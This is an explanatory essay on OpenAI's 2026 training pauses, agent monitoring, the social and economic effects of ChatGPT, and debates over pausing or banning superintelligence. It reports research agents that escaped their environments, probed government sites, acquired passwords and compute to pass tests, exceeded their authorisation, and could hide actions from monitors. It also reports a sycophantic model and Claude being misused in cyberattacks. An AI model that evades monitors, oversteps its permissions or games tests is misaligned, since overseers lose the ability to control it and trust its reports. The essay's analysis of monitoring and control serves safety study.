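OpenAI responded first by stopping its most capable models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters. On 18 August it announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI was also cautious because early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks.

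OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

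On 28 September, with training still suspended, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving a product that customers were waiting for was costly, and it is better evidence of caution than a promise in a charter. But the decision concerned one model, and Epoch AI later tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own office work.

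During the 11-day September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It also restricted internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

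The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a separate review by METR and Redwood earlier that year had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

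The pauses show that OpenAI can stop training briefly when it sees a danger, but not whether it would stop for long. OpenAI wrote in November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to similar standards. Eleven days is a short time to repair a set of computer systems, let alone to fix whatever made the agents try to leave them.

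### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI now relies heavily on monitoring. Its most capable models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before and between actions, and other AI systems check this text for signs of trouble. In the Hugging Face records, agents often stated plainly that they were cheating, so a monitor had plenty of evidence.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a competitor gains by skipping this kind of precaution.

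Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only while the reasoning is readable and honest. If developers penalise a model for writing suspicious thoughts, it may learn to stop writing them without changing its behaviour. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during training. It presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis.

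On 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable". GPT-6 Astra is part of this trend. OpenAI therefore wants monitorability to be the first condition for building more capable systems, under limits it has proposed for the whole industry.

Researchers disagree about how long monitoring will remain useful. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter asked whether it would still make sense in a year. Another replied that models' reasoning was getting harder to read but was still legible, and that companies could train models to write more clearly. A third was more worried about the number of agents. An employee who receives alerts from thousands of them reads summaries written by other AI systems, and may not be able to tell from any single agent's record that a group is cooperating.

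### From these agents to AGI

The 2026 incidents show that training has not made capable agents reliably stay within their tasks, and that outside controls reduce the problem a great deal. Ordinary customers faced much less danger than Hugging Face did, because OpenAI applied more safeguards to the products it sold.

The implications for AGI are less clear. An optimist can point out that the July agents had instructions to hack, impossible tasks and few safeguards, all of which OpenAI can change. The company has begun to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. The agents were also pursuing a test score and showed little sign of seeking power for its own sake. If AGI grows out of systems like these, developers may be able to correct its faults one at a time, which was the premise of the 2022 plan.

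A pessimist can reply that the agents did many of the things Bostrom had predicted, even though nobody had given them a harmful goal. They acquired passwords and computing resources because these were useful for passing a test. A more capable system with a different goal would have the same reasons to acquire them and would be better at it.

A monitor is also more likely to catch at least one misbehaving agent when there are many of them, though this advantage may not last. Suppose a monitor has only a 1 percent chance of catching each of 1,200 misbehaving agents. If the chances are independent, it will almost certainly catch at least one, since the probability of missing them all is 0.99^1200, or about 0.000006. But copies of one model tend to reason in similar ways, and if they all learn the same way of hiding their reasoning, the monitor may miss all 1,200.

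The investigation was also an unplanned trial of the last part of OpenAI's plan, in which AI helps people oversee stronger AI. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents as assistants to read most of them, with about $400,000 worth of computing. They could not have done the work in six days without them. But the assistants overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an assistant failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously, and a second assistant then suggested that the first had been too harsh.

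METR found no sign that the assistants had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. Using a different company's model would reduce the risk that overseer and agent share faults, but it would not help people check an argument none of them can follow.

OpenAI has warned that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and has promised to slow down or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough. The Superalignment team's four years would have ended in July 2027, eight months before OpenAI's target date for an AI that carries out research on its own.

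## 2022–2026: who has gained and who has lost so far

OpenAI's founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Since the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, doctors and OpenAI itself have collected a good deal of evidence about who gains and who loses from its products.

The effects of present systems are weak evidence about AGI. A chatbot that drafts an accountant's letters may make her more valuable to her employer, but a system that did all her work for a few dollars could leave her without a job. Today's harms also can't show how likely a catastrophe is. Present effects still bear on the founders' claim that humanity can share in the gains, because companies and governments are already deciding who gets the strongest systems, who owns the shares and what happens when a product hurts someone. If they can't spread the gains from chatbots, they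 will probably find it harder to spread those from AGI, because its owners would have much more to lose by sharing.

### Who uses ChatGPT

By July 2025, about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team of OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard. They used software to sort 1.5 million conversations by topic so that no researcher had to read them.

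Early users were mostly men. Among users whose names suggest their sex, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent by July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. About 70 percent of use was unrelated to work. Chatterji and colleagues found that work use was more common among educated people in highly paid professions, so the people best placed to raise their incomes with ChatGPT's help often had higher incomes already.

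OpenAI also reported that adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Growth rates can mislead when one country starts from almost nothing. If use rises from 1 to 4 percent of adults in a poor country and from 20 to 30 percent in a rich one, it has grown much faster in the poor country, but the gap has widened from 19 to 26 percentage points.

In its policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI wrote that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, "mirroring the broader global workforce". This is weak evidence that its users mirror the workforce. If 95 percent of workers earn less than $100,000, most users would still earn less than that even if high earners were ten times as likely to use ChatGPT.

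Outsiders can't check much of this. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, points out that in such reports, companies guess users' demographics from their names and release only summary statistics.

People in poorer countries also use chatbots for different things. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compared the main purpose of each user's conversations with national income. In two thirds of countries, most users mainly used AI for schooling. Schooling use was more common in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), while leisure use rose with income (0.69). A student with no tutor may gain more from a chatbot than a rich user planning a holiday. But the pattern may only reflect that early adopters in poor countries were more often students, and the study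 did not measure how much users learned.

Cost still limits access. A $20 monthly subscription takes 0.3 percent of an annual income of $80,000 and 12 percent of an income of $2,000. OpenAI has a free version, and in 2025 it introduced a plan in India for under $5 a month. Security concerns also limit access. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of approved partners at first. That may have been prudent, but models will be harder to distribute evenly as they become more dangerous.

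### What controlled studies found about productivity

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues hired 95 programmers to write a simple web server and gave a random half GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on an OpenAI model. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a saving of 56 percent. The true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 89 percent. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

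In another experiment from 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own fields. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40 percent less time and produced work that other professionals rated 18 percent higher in quality. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant gradually, comparing agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant solved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents solved 34 percent more, while the most experienced gained little. Both studies suggest that AI can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers in the same job, which is some of the best evidence for the founders' hope that the benefits would be shared evenly.

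The most striking contrary result came from METR. Becker and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Surveys in which workers estimate their own time savings therefore look unreliable. The study used AI tools from early 2025, which are now well out of date. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, the results pointed towards a speed-up, but the new estimate was hard to trust because some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

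Faster coding also doesn't always lead to more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. With increases of that size, a team that used to make 10 code changes per release would now make about 22. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a review of this research, adds that new applications multiplied in software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use.

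Some of the extra effort goes into coordination and checking. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites a study in which open-source projects using an AI assistant received more contributions but needed more discussion to handle them. It also describes a physicist supervising a coding agent who found a physically invalid calculation in a program that had passed its numerical tests.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) tracked open-source projects before and after they adopted AI. Average monthly code changes fell from 19.2 to 7.7, but a closer analysis showed no reliable change at the moment of adoption. The projects weren't chosen at random, so the drop is poor evidence that AI slowed them down. The drop is also hard to reconcile with a large, general increase in output.

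### Science and mathematics

The clearest scientific benefits so far came from Google DeepMind. It offers AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins for free, so biologists in Lagos and at Harvard can use the same data. In 2025 its program AlphaEvolve found an algebraically verifiable way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 required.

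Early evidence also comes from patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease and tested it on 71 people for 12 weeks. Average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The trial was small and mainly tested safety, so larger trials might not confirm the benefit.

OpenAI's largest claims are harder to assess. Mathematicians may need years to check its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. In August 2025 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences reported that an OpenAI model had redesigned proteins used to turn adult cells into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised key markers of this change more than fiftyfold, but any treatment is still many years away. Altman had invested $180 million in Retro.

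### Young workers in exposed jobs

Many people fear that AI will first remove the jobs in which beginners learn a profession. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for evidence of this in payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After allowing for changes at each firm, they found that since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same exposed jobs held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

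Remote work may explain part of this. The jobs most exposed to AI are done at a computer, so they are also the easiest to do from home. Beginners are harder to train remotely. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received more comments on their code, and that young engineers benefited most. Firms with remote staff might therefore prefer to hire experienced workers even without AI. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

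Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in jobs that people can't easily do from home, and when they excluded technology companies. This suggests that remote work isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't prove that AI is the cause, because the study wasn't a randomized experiment and the decline began when few employers had done much with ChatGPT.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a more reassuring result in Denmark, where they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their estimates ruled out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 1 percent in either direction. Denmark's labour market differs from America's, and their data end in 2024. An average can also hide losses among beginners, who are a small part of the workforce. Still, the result suggests that AI's early effect on jobs was on who got hired,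 with little change for most people already in work.

### Mental health

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.07 percent (about 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent (about 1.2 million) had conversations with explicit indications of suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15 percent (about 1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

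These numbers don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In any group of 800 million, many people are already suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will tell a chatbot about it. To measure harm, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT. Some may have got help because it urged them to. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so its estimates might change substantially.

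The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who took his own life at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

In an experiment that comes closer to measuring cause and effect, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation and the use of voice or text, but not how much people used it, so lonely people may have used it more.

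There is better evidence that OpenAI's training can make such harms worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model flattered users excessively and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had learned to please people, the weakness of training on human approval. OpenAI later said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians and cut undesirable answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. The figure comes from OpenAI's own tests, but it suggests that a company can reduce this kind of harm once it decides to measure it.

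### Misuse in cyberattacks

Criminals and governments also gain from AI. In November 2025, OpenAI's rival Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. They broke into only a few of their targets. Claude also hindered them by reporting passwords that did not work.

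OpenAI said in October 2025 that since early 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. It thought they mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and had not gained new means of attack from its models. Nine months later OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, so that finding is now out of date as a guide to what AI can do. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. But an attacker can use a new model on the day it appears, while a hospital with old computers and no security staff may wait years to benefit.

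### Who gets the money

Users probably receive most of the value of chatbots. Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated from the answers that it was worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, beyond what they paid for it, while the main companies earned about $7 billion from it there. The estimate is rough, because people aren't good at pricing things they get for free, but it fits the history of technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and nearly all the rest went to consumers.

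Past experience may be a poor guide to AGI. Consumers gained from cheaper goods while most still earned wages to buy them. If AGI did most paid work, income would come mainly from owning companies, chips and land, and who owned the shares would matter much more.

Ownership of OpenAI is very uneven. After the 2025 reorganisation, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation together held just over half of the company, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, of which about $3 billion, or about 2.5 percent, came from individuals through their banks, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026).

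In November OpenAI received a further $11 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Investors in the wider round included the venture capital firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz and a group from the United Arab Emirates. The $1.25 trillion valuation was about 47 percent higher than in March. Another investor, T. Rowe Price, manages retirement savings, so some of the gain may reach ordinary households, though most of it is unrealized until the owners can sell.

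OpenAI's staff have been able to sell some of their shares. In August 2026 the company bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, after sales of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The August purchase was about seven times the total grants the Foundation had approved in the eight months to December. The founders had planned to keep their researchers' wealth from depending on OpenAI's success.

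### OpenAI's plans for sharing the gains

In the principles he published in April 2026, Altman promised to resist the concentration of power and to work for "universal prosperity". He wrote that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, and that governments might need new economic models so that everyone could share in the gains.

Two months later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced a "third phase" of the company in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). OpenAI had begun with research and then turned that research into products. It would now try to make advanced AI abundant, cheap and easy to use. Their three goals were to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy while working to share the gains widely, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

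A personal AGI would be extremely useful, but it might not provide an income. If everyone had one that could draw up a legal contract, nobody would pay much for a contract, and most of what people did pay would go to whoever owned the computers the AGI ran on. People might still live better, because legal advice, teaching and medical advice would be nearly free. But they would still need money for rent, so plans for spreading access to AGI can't replace plans for spreading income.

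In April, OpenAI's 13-page paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested shorter working weeks and a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. OpenAI's June policy agenda also mentions benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, as part of a "more ambitious" programme that the company would develop with policymakers.

Altman has gone furthest on the wealth fund. By July he was discussing with the Trump administration whether OpenAI and other American AI companies should each give the government 5 percent of their shares. Ziady valued OpenAI's 5 percent at $42.6 billion, and the deal might need an act of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a transfer of 50 percent of the voting shares of American AI companies. His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American a dividend of $1,000 a year, according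 to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

At November's valuation, 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of 340 million Americans. A yearly dividend on those shares would be much smaller. The fund would pay nothing to the other 96 percent of humanity, whom OpenAI's mission includes. Divided among 8.2 billion people, the same shares would be worth less than $8 per person.

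A government stake could also distort decisions about safety. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of an OpenAI model. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* warned that a government with shares to protect would be more likely to rescue the company with public money.

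Critics of the April paper mostly liked its ideas but doubted that they would bind OpenAI. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions for Fortune in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the US Senate, said most of the ideas had been familiar for years and that the problem was "the gap between naming the solutions and building real mechanisms". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", because changes on this scale need long political campaigns. He suggested that the industry put its lobbying money behind them.

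Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has clashed with OpenAI, thought the paper was a real improvement on earlier ones. But he noted that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. In June, OpenAI's policy agenda supported that law. The company may have sincerely changed its mind, but the contrast also shows why critics want to see how it spends its money.

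As OpenAI's defenders can point out, a company has no power to set taxes or redesign welfare, so it can only propose most of what is in the April paper. That doesn't explain why OpenAI has made so few commitments about things it does control, such as how much of its profit it will give away or how much free access it will guarantee. It removed one such commitment, the old cap on investors' profits. Altman also reserved the right to change his principles, and promised only to be open about when and why.

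### Why there is no single net figure

OpenAI wrote in its April paper that AI's benefits "will far outweigh its challenges", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI releases its vague vision for reorganizing society around superintelligence* reported. It also acknowledged in the paper that AI systems might become uncontrollable. Nobody can check the claim about benefits by adding up the gains and losses, partly because they have no common unit. Adding them up would require someone to decide how many hours of saved work make up for one suicide, or whether $100 matters more to a farmer in Nigeria than to an engineer in California.

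The possibility of catastrophe is a bigger obstacle. Suppose that AI raises the output of a $120 trillion world economy by 5 percent for 25 years. The benefit, B, is then $6 trillion a year, or $150 trillion in all. Suppose also that there is a probability p of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people before anyone enjoys the benefit, and let C be its cost. The expected net benefit is

(1 − p) × B − p × C

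If each life is valued at $1 million, C is $8,000 trillion. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million per life, C is $80,000 trillion.

| Probability of catastrophe | Net benefit at $1 million a life | Net benefit at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$142 trillion | +$70 trillion |
| 1% | +$69 trillion | −$652 trillion |
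| 2% | −$13 trillion | −$1,453 trillion |
| 8% | −$502 trillion | −$6,262 trillion |

The benefit and the loss cancel out when p equals B / (B + C), which is about 1.8 percent at $1 million a life and 0.19 percent at the higher value. Better evidence about productivity would hardly change this, since even doubling the benefit would raise the break-even probability at $1 million a life only to 3.6 percent.

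A supporter of AGI can fairly object that the example leaves out lives saved. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI prevented a twentieth of those deaths for 25 years, it would save 75 million lives. Valuing each life at $1 million raises the break-even probability from 1.8 to 2.7 percent. A critic can reply that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who counts those generations will accept far less risk.

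The answer depends mostly on p, and experts' estimates of it vary widely, from 8 percent among Müller and Bostrom's most-cited researchers to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it might be zero. OpenAI's leaders take the danger seriously. In November 2026 they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

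The founders' bet also depends on what OpenAI has changed. If other companies would have brought the same benefits a year later, OpenAI deserves credit for one extra year of those benefits, worth $6 trillion in this example. If each life is valued at $1 million, an increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of catastrophe would cancel that gain, and nobody can measure the risk anywhere near that precisely.

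## 2023–2026: whether to stop, slow down or set limits

If building AGI might kill everyone, people could delay it or decide never to build it. OpenAI's founders ruled this out from the start. In May 2015 Altman concluded that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and he based his case for a new laboratory on that conclusion.

### The pause letter and a proposed authority

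On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI introduced GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Yoshua Bengio and eventually more than 30,000 other people signed it. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to stop.

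No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause, though he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. Musk had signed the letter but announced xAI that July.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and it could inspect systems, restrict their release and require audits. Governments might also agree to limit how much the best systems improved each year.

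The three still believed it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". They thought a ban would require something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. This is hard to reconcile with their own proposal, because an authority able to inspect and restrict every powerful AI project would already have most of what it needed to stop one.

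### A prohibition with conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

Unlike a six-month pause, which ends regardless of what has been learned, this prohibition would last until its conditions were met. It would also leave companies free to build weaker systems. But the statement does not specify who decides whether scientists agree, and it is hard to see how they could agree about a machine that nobody has built. Engineers can judge the safety of a nuclear reactor before switching it on because they have a well-tested theory of how reactors fail. AI researchers have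 no comparable theory, so the prohibition might last a very long time, though its supporters would probably see the lack of a theory as a reason for having it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the strongest case for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and nobody can tell from a system's parameters what it wants.
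2. A system that performs well in training may want something else. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and people then invented sweeteners that contain almost none.
3. Whatever strange goal a superintelligence ends up with, keeping people alive and free is very unlikely to be the best way to achieve it.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
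5. Nobody gets a second try, because the first failure kills the people who would have learned from it.

They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die, so it would make no difference whether Google or OpenAI got there first. They want a treaty that puts all large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, and governments willing to destroy a data centre that breaks it.

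Critics of the second premise reply that developers, unlike evolution, can test a system, look inside it and retrain it. The philosopher William MacAskill made this point in his review of the book and added that a slightly misaligned system need not be murderous. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Training cut covert behaviour in OpenAI's models about thirtyfold, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned to pursue test scores in ways nobody wanted.

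Narayanan and Kapoor reject the fourth premise, arguing that what an AI can do depends on the access people give it and the strength of their defences. Others reject the fifth, arguing that weaker systems will fail first, in ways that humanity can survive. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system able to defeat humanity is in a different position from every earlier system, so earlier tests cannot show what it will do.

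The argument is a persuasive reason to doubt that anyone can build a superintelligence safely now, but it is less persuasive as proof that everyone would die, because near-certain death follows only if all five premises are nearly certain. A much lower probability of extinction is enough to justify a ban. A person who thinks the chance is one in ten and values lives as American regulators do already has good reason to support one.

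### What waiting costs

Delay also means more deaths, since about 60 million people die each year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He counted only the interests of people alive now.

His simplest calculation compares life expectancies. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Let p be the probability that it kills everyone immediately. Building it then gives people more expected years of life if

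(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only doubled the time people have left, from 40 years to 80, the break-even risk would be 50 percent.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also examined when to build it, since safety researchers can use a delay to reduce the risk. In a simplified version of the problem, let p be the risk of launching now, q the risk of launching a year from now, and m the share of people who die in a year. Someone alive today has a 1 − p chance of enjoying the benefits if the launch is now, and a (1 − m) × (1 − q) chance if it is next year. Waiting is better if the second number is larger.

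With 60 million deaths among 8 billion people, m is 0.75 percent. If the risk falls from 20 to 18 percent in a year, waiting raises the chance from 80 to 81.4 percent. The table repeats the comparison year after year, starting from a 20 percent risk and using invented rates of improvement.

| Fall in the risk each year | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| By half | 4 years | 1.3% |
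| By a quarter | 7 years | 2.7% |
| By a tenth | 10 years | 7.0% |
| By a twentieth | 9 years | 12.6% |
| By a fiftieth | None | 20% |

The best wait is short if safety research quickly makes the risk small, and zero if research hardly helps, because people would die during the wait for little gain in safety. Bostrom concluded that under many assumptions the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

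The choice also depends on age. In the first-year example, a healthy 20-year-old should prefer to wait, but an 80-year-old with a 6 percent chance of dying within the year should prefer an immediate launch, because waiting lowers her chance of a good outcome from 80 to 77 percent.

The most important assumption is that only people now alive count. Bostrom himself had calculated in 2003 that if all possible future people count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Most people's values probably lie between these two views. Many would accept a somewhat shorter life to improve the chance that their grandchildren will live.

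### Whether anyone could enforce a stop

A company or country that stops alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up. American companies fear one another, and both they and the American government fear China. An agreement can remove this fear only if each side can check that the others are keeping to it.

The hardware makes that easier than Altman's 2015 email suggested. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Large training runs also need many chips. A run of 10^26 calculations would keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days if each did 400 trillion useful calculations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would use about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A government would struggle to hide many data centres of this size.

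In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors might check what such chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was training. The owner would give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the run to see whether the results matched the saved copies. They would also need to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could train a model on chips the inspectors did not know about.

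Better training methods make all this harder. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, the number of chips required would drop from 32,000 to about 1,200 in three years, few enough to fit in an ordinary building. A limit based on computing power can also already miss important models. California's law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

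A slowdown is harder to check than a complete stop, because companies would still use their chips for permitted work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed capping the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. The cap needs a definition of that work that holds even when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then a company would have no reason to use its remaining computing for safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some work and, in doubtful cases, prefer to count too much rather than too little.

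Altman was probably right that a permanent, worldwide ban was not achievable, because it would have to survive every change of government and every improvement in chips and methods. He was too pessimistic about delay. A few governments control the supply of chips, and a few companies train the strongest models, so an agreement among them could probably slow progress by years. The main obstacle was that they did not want one. Founding another laboratory also made Altman's claim a little truer, because one more organisation would have to agree to stop.

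### The builders ask for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thought the disagreement between the letter's supporters and opponents was partly about how fast AI would move if nobody intervened. In his view, the opponents wanted fast progress but imagined something much slower than the supporters feared.

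Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry together control the pace of development, and that the United States seek an understanding with China while restricting its access to chips. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

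Outsiders would need something to evaluate, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggested tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

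On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the law would require companies to assess the risks of advanced models and let independent testers examine them, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. This would limit recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one with less and less human involvement. Meanwhile, Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

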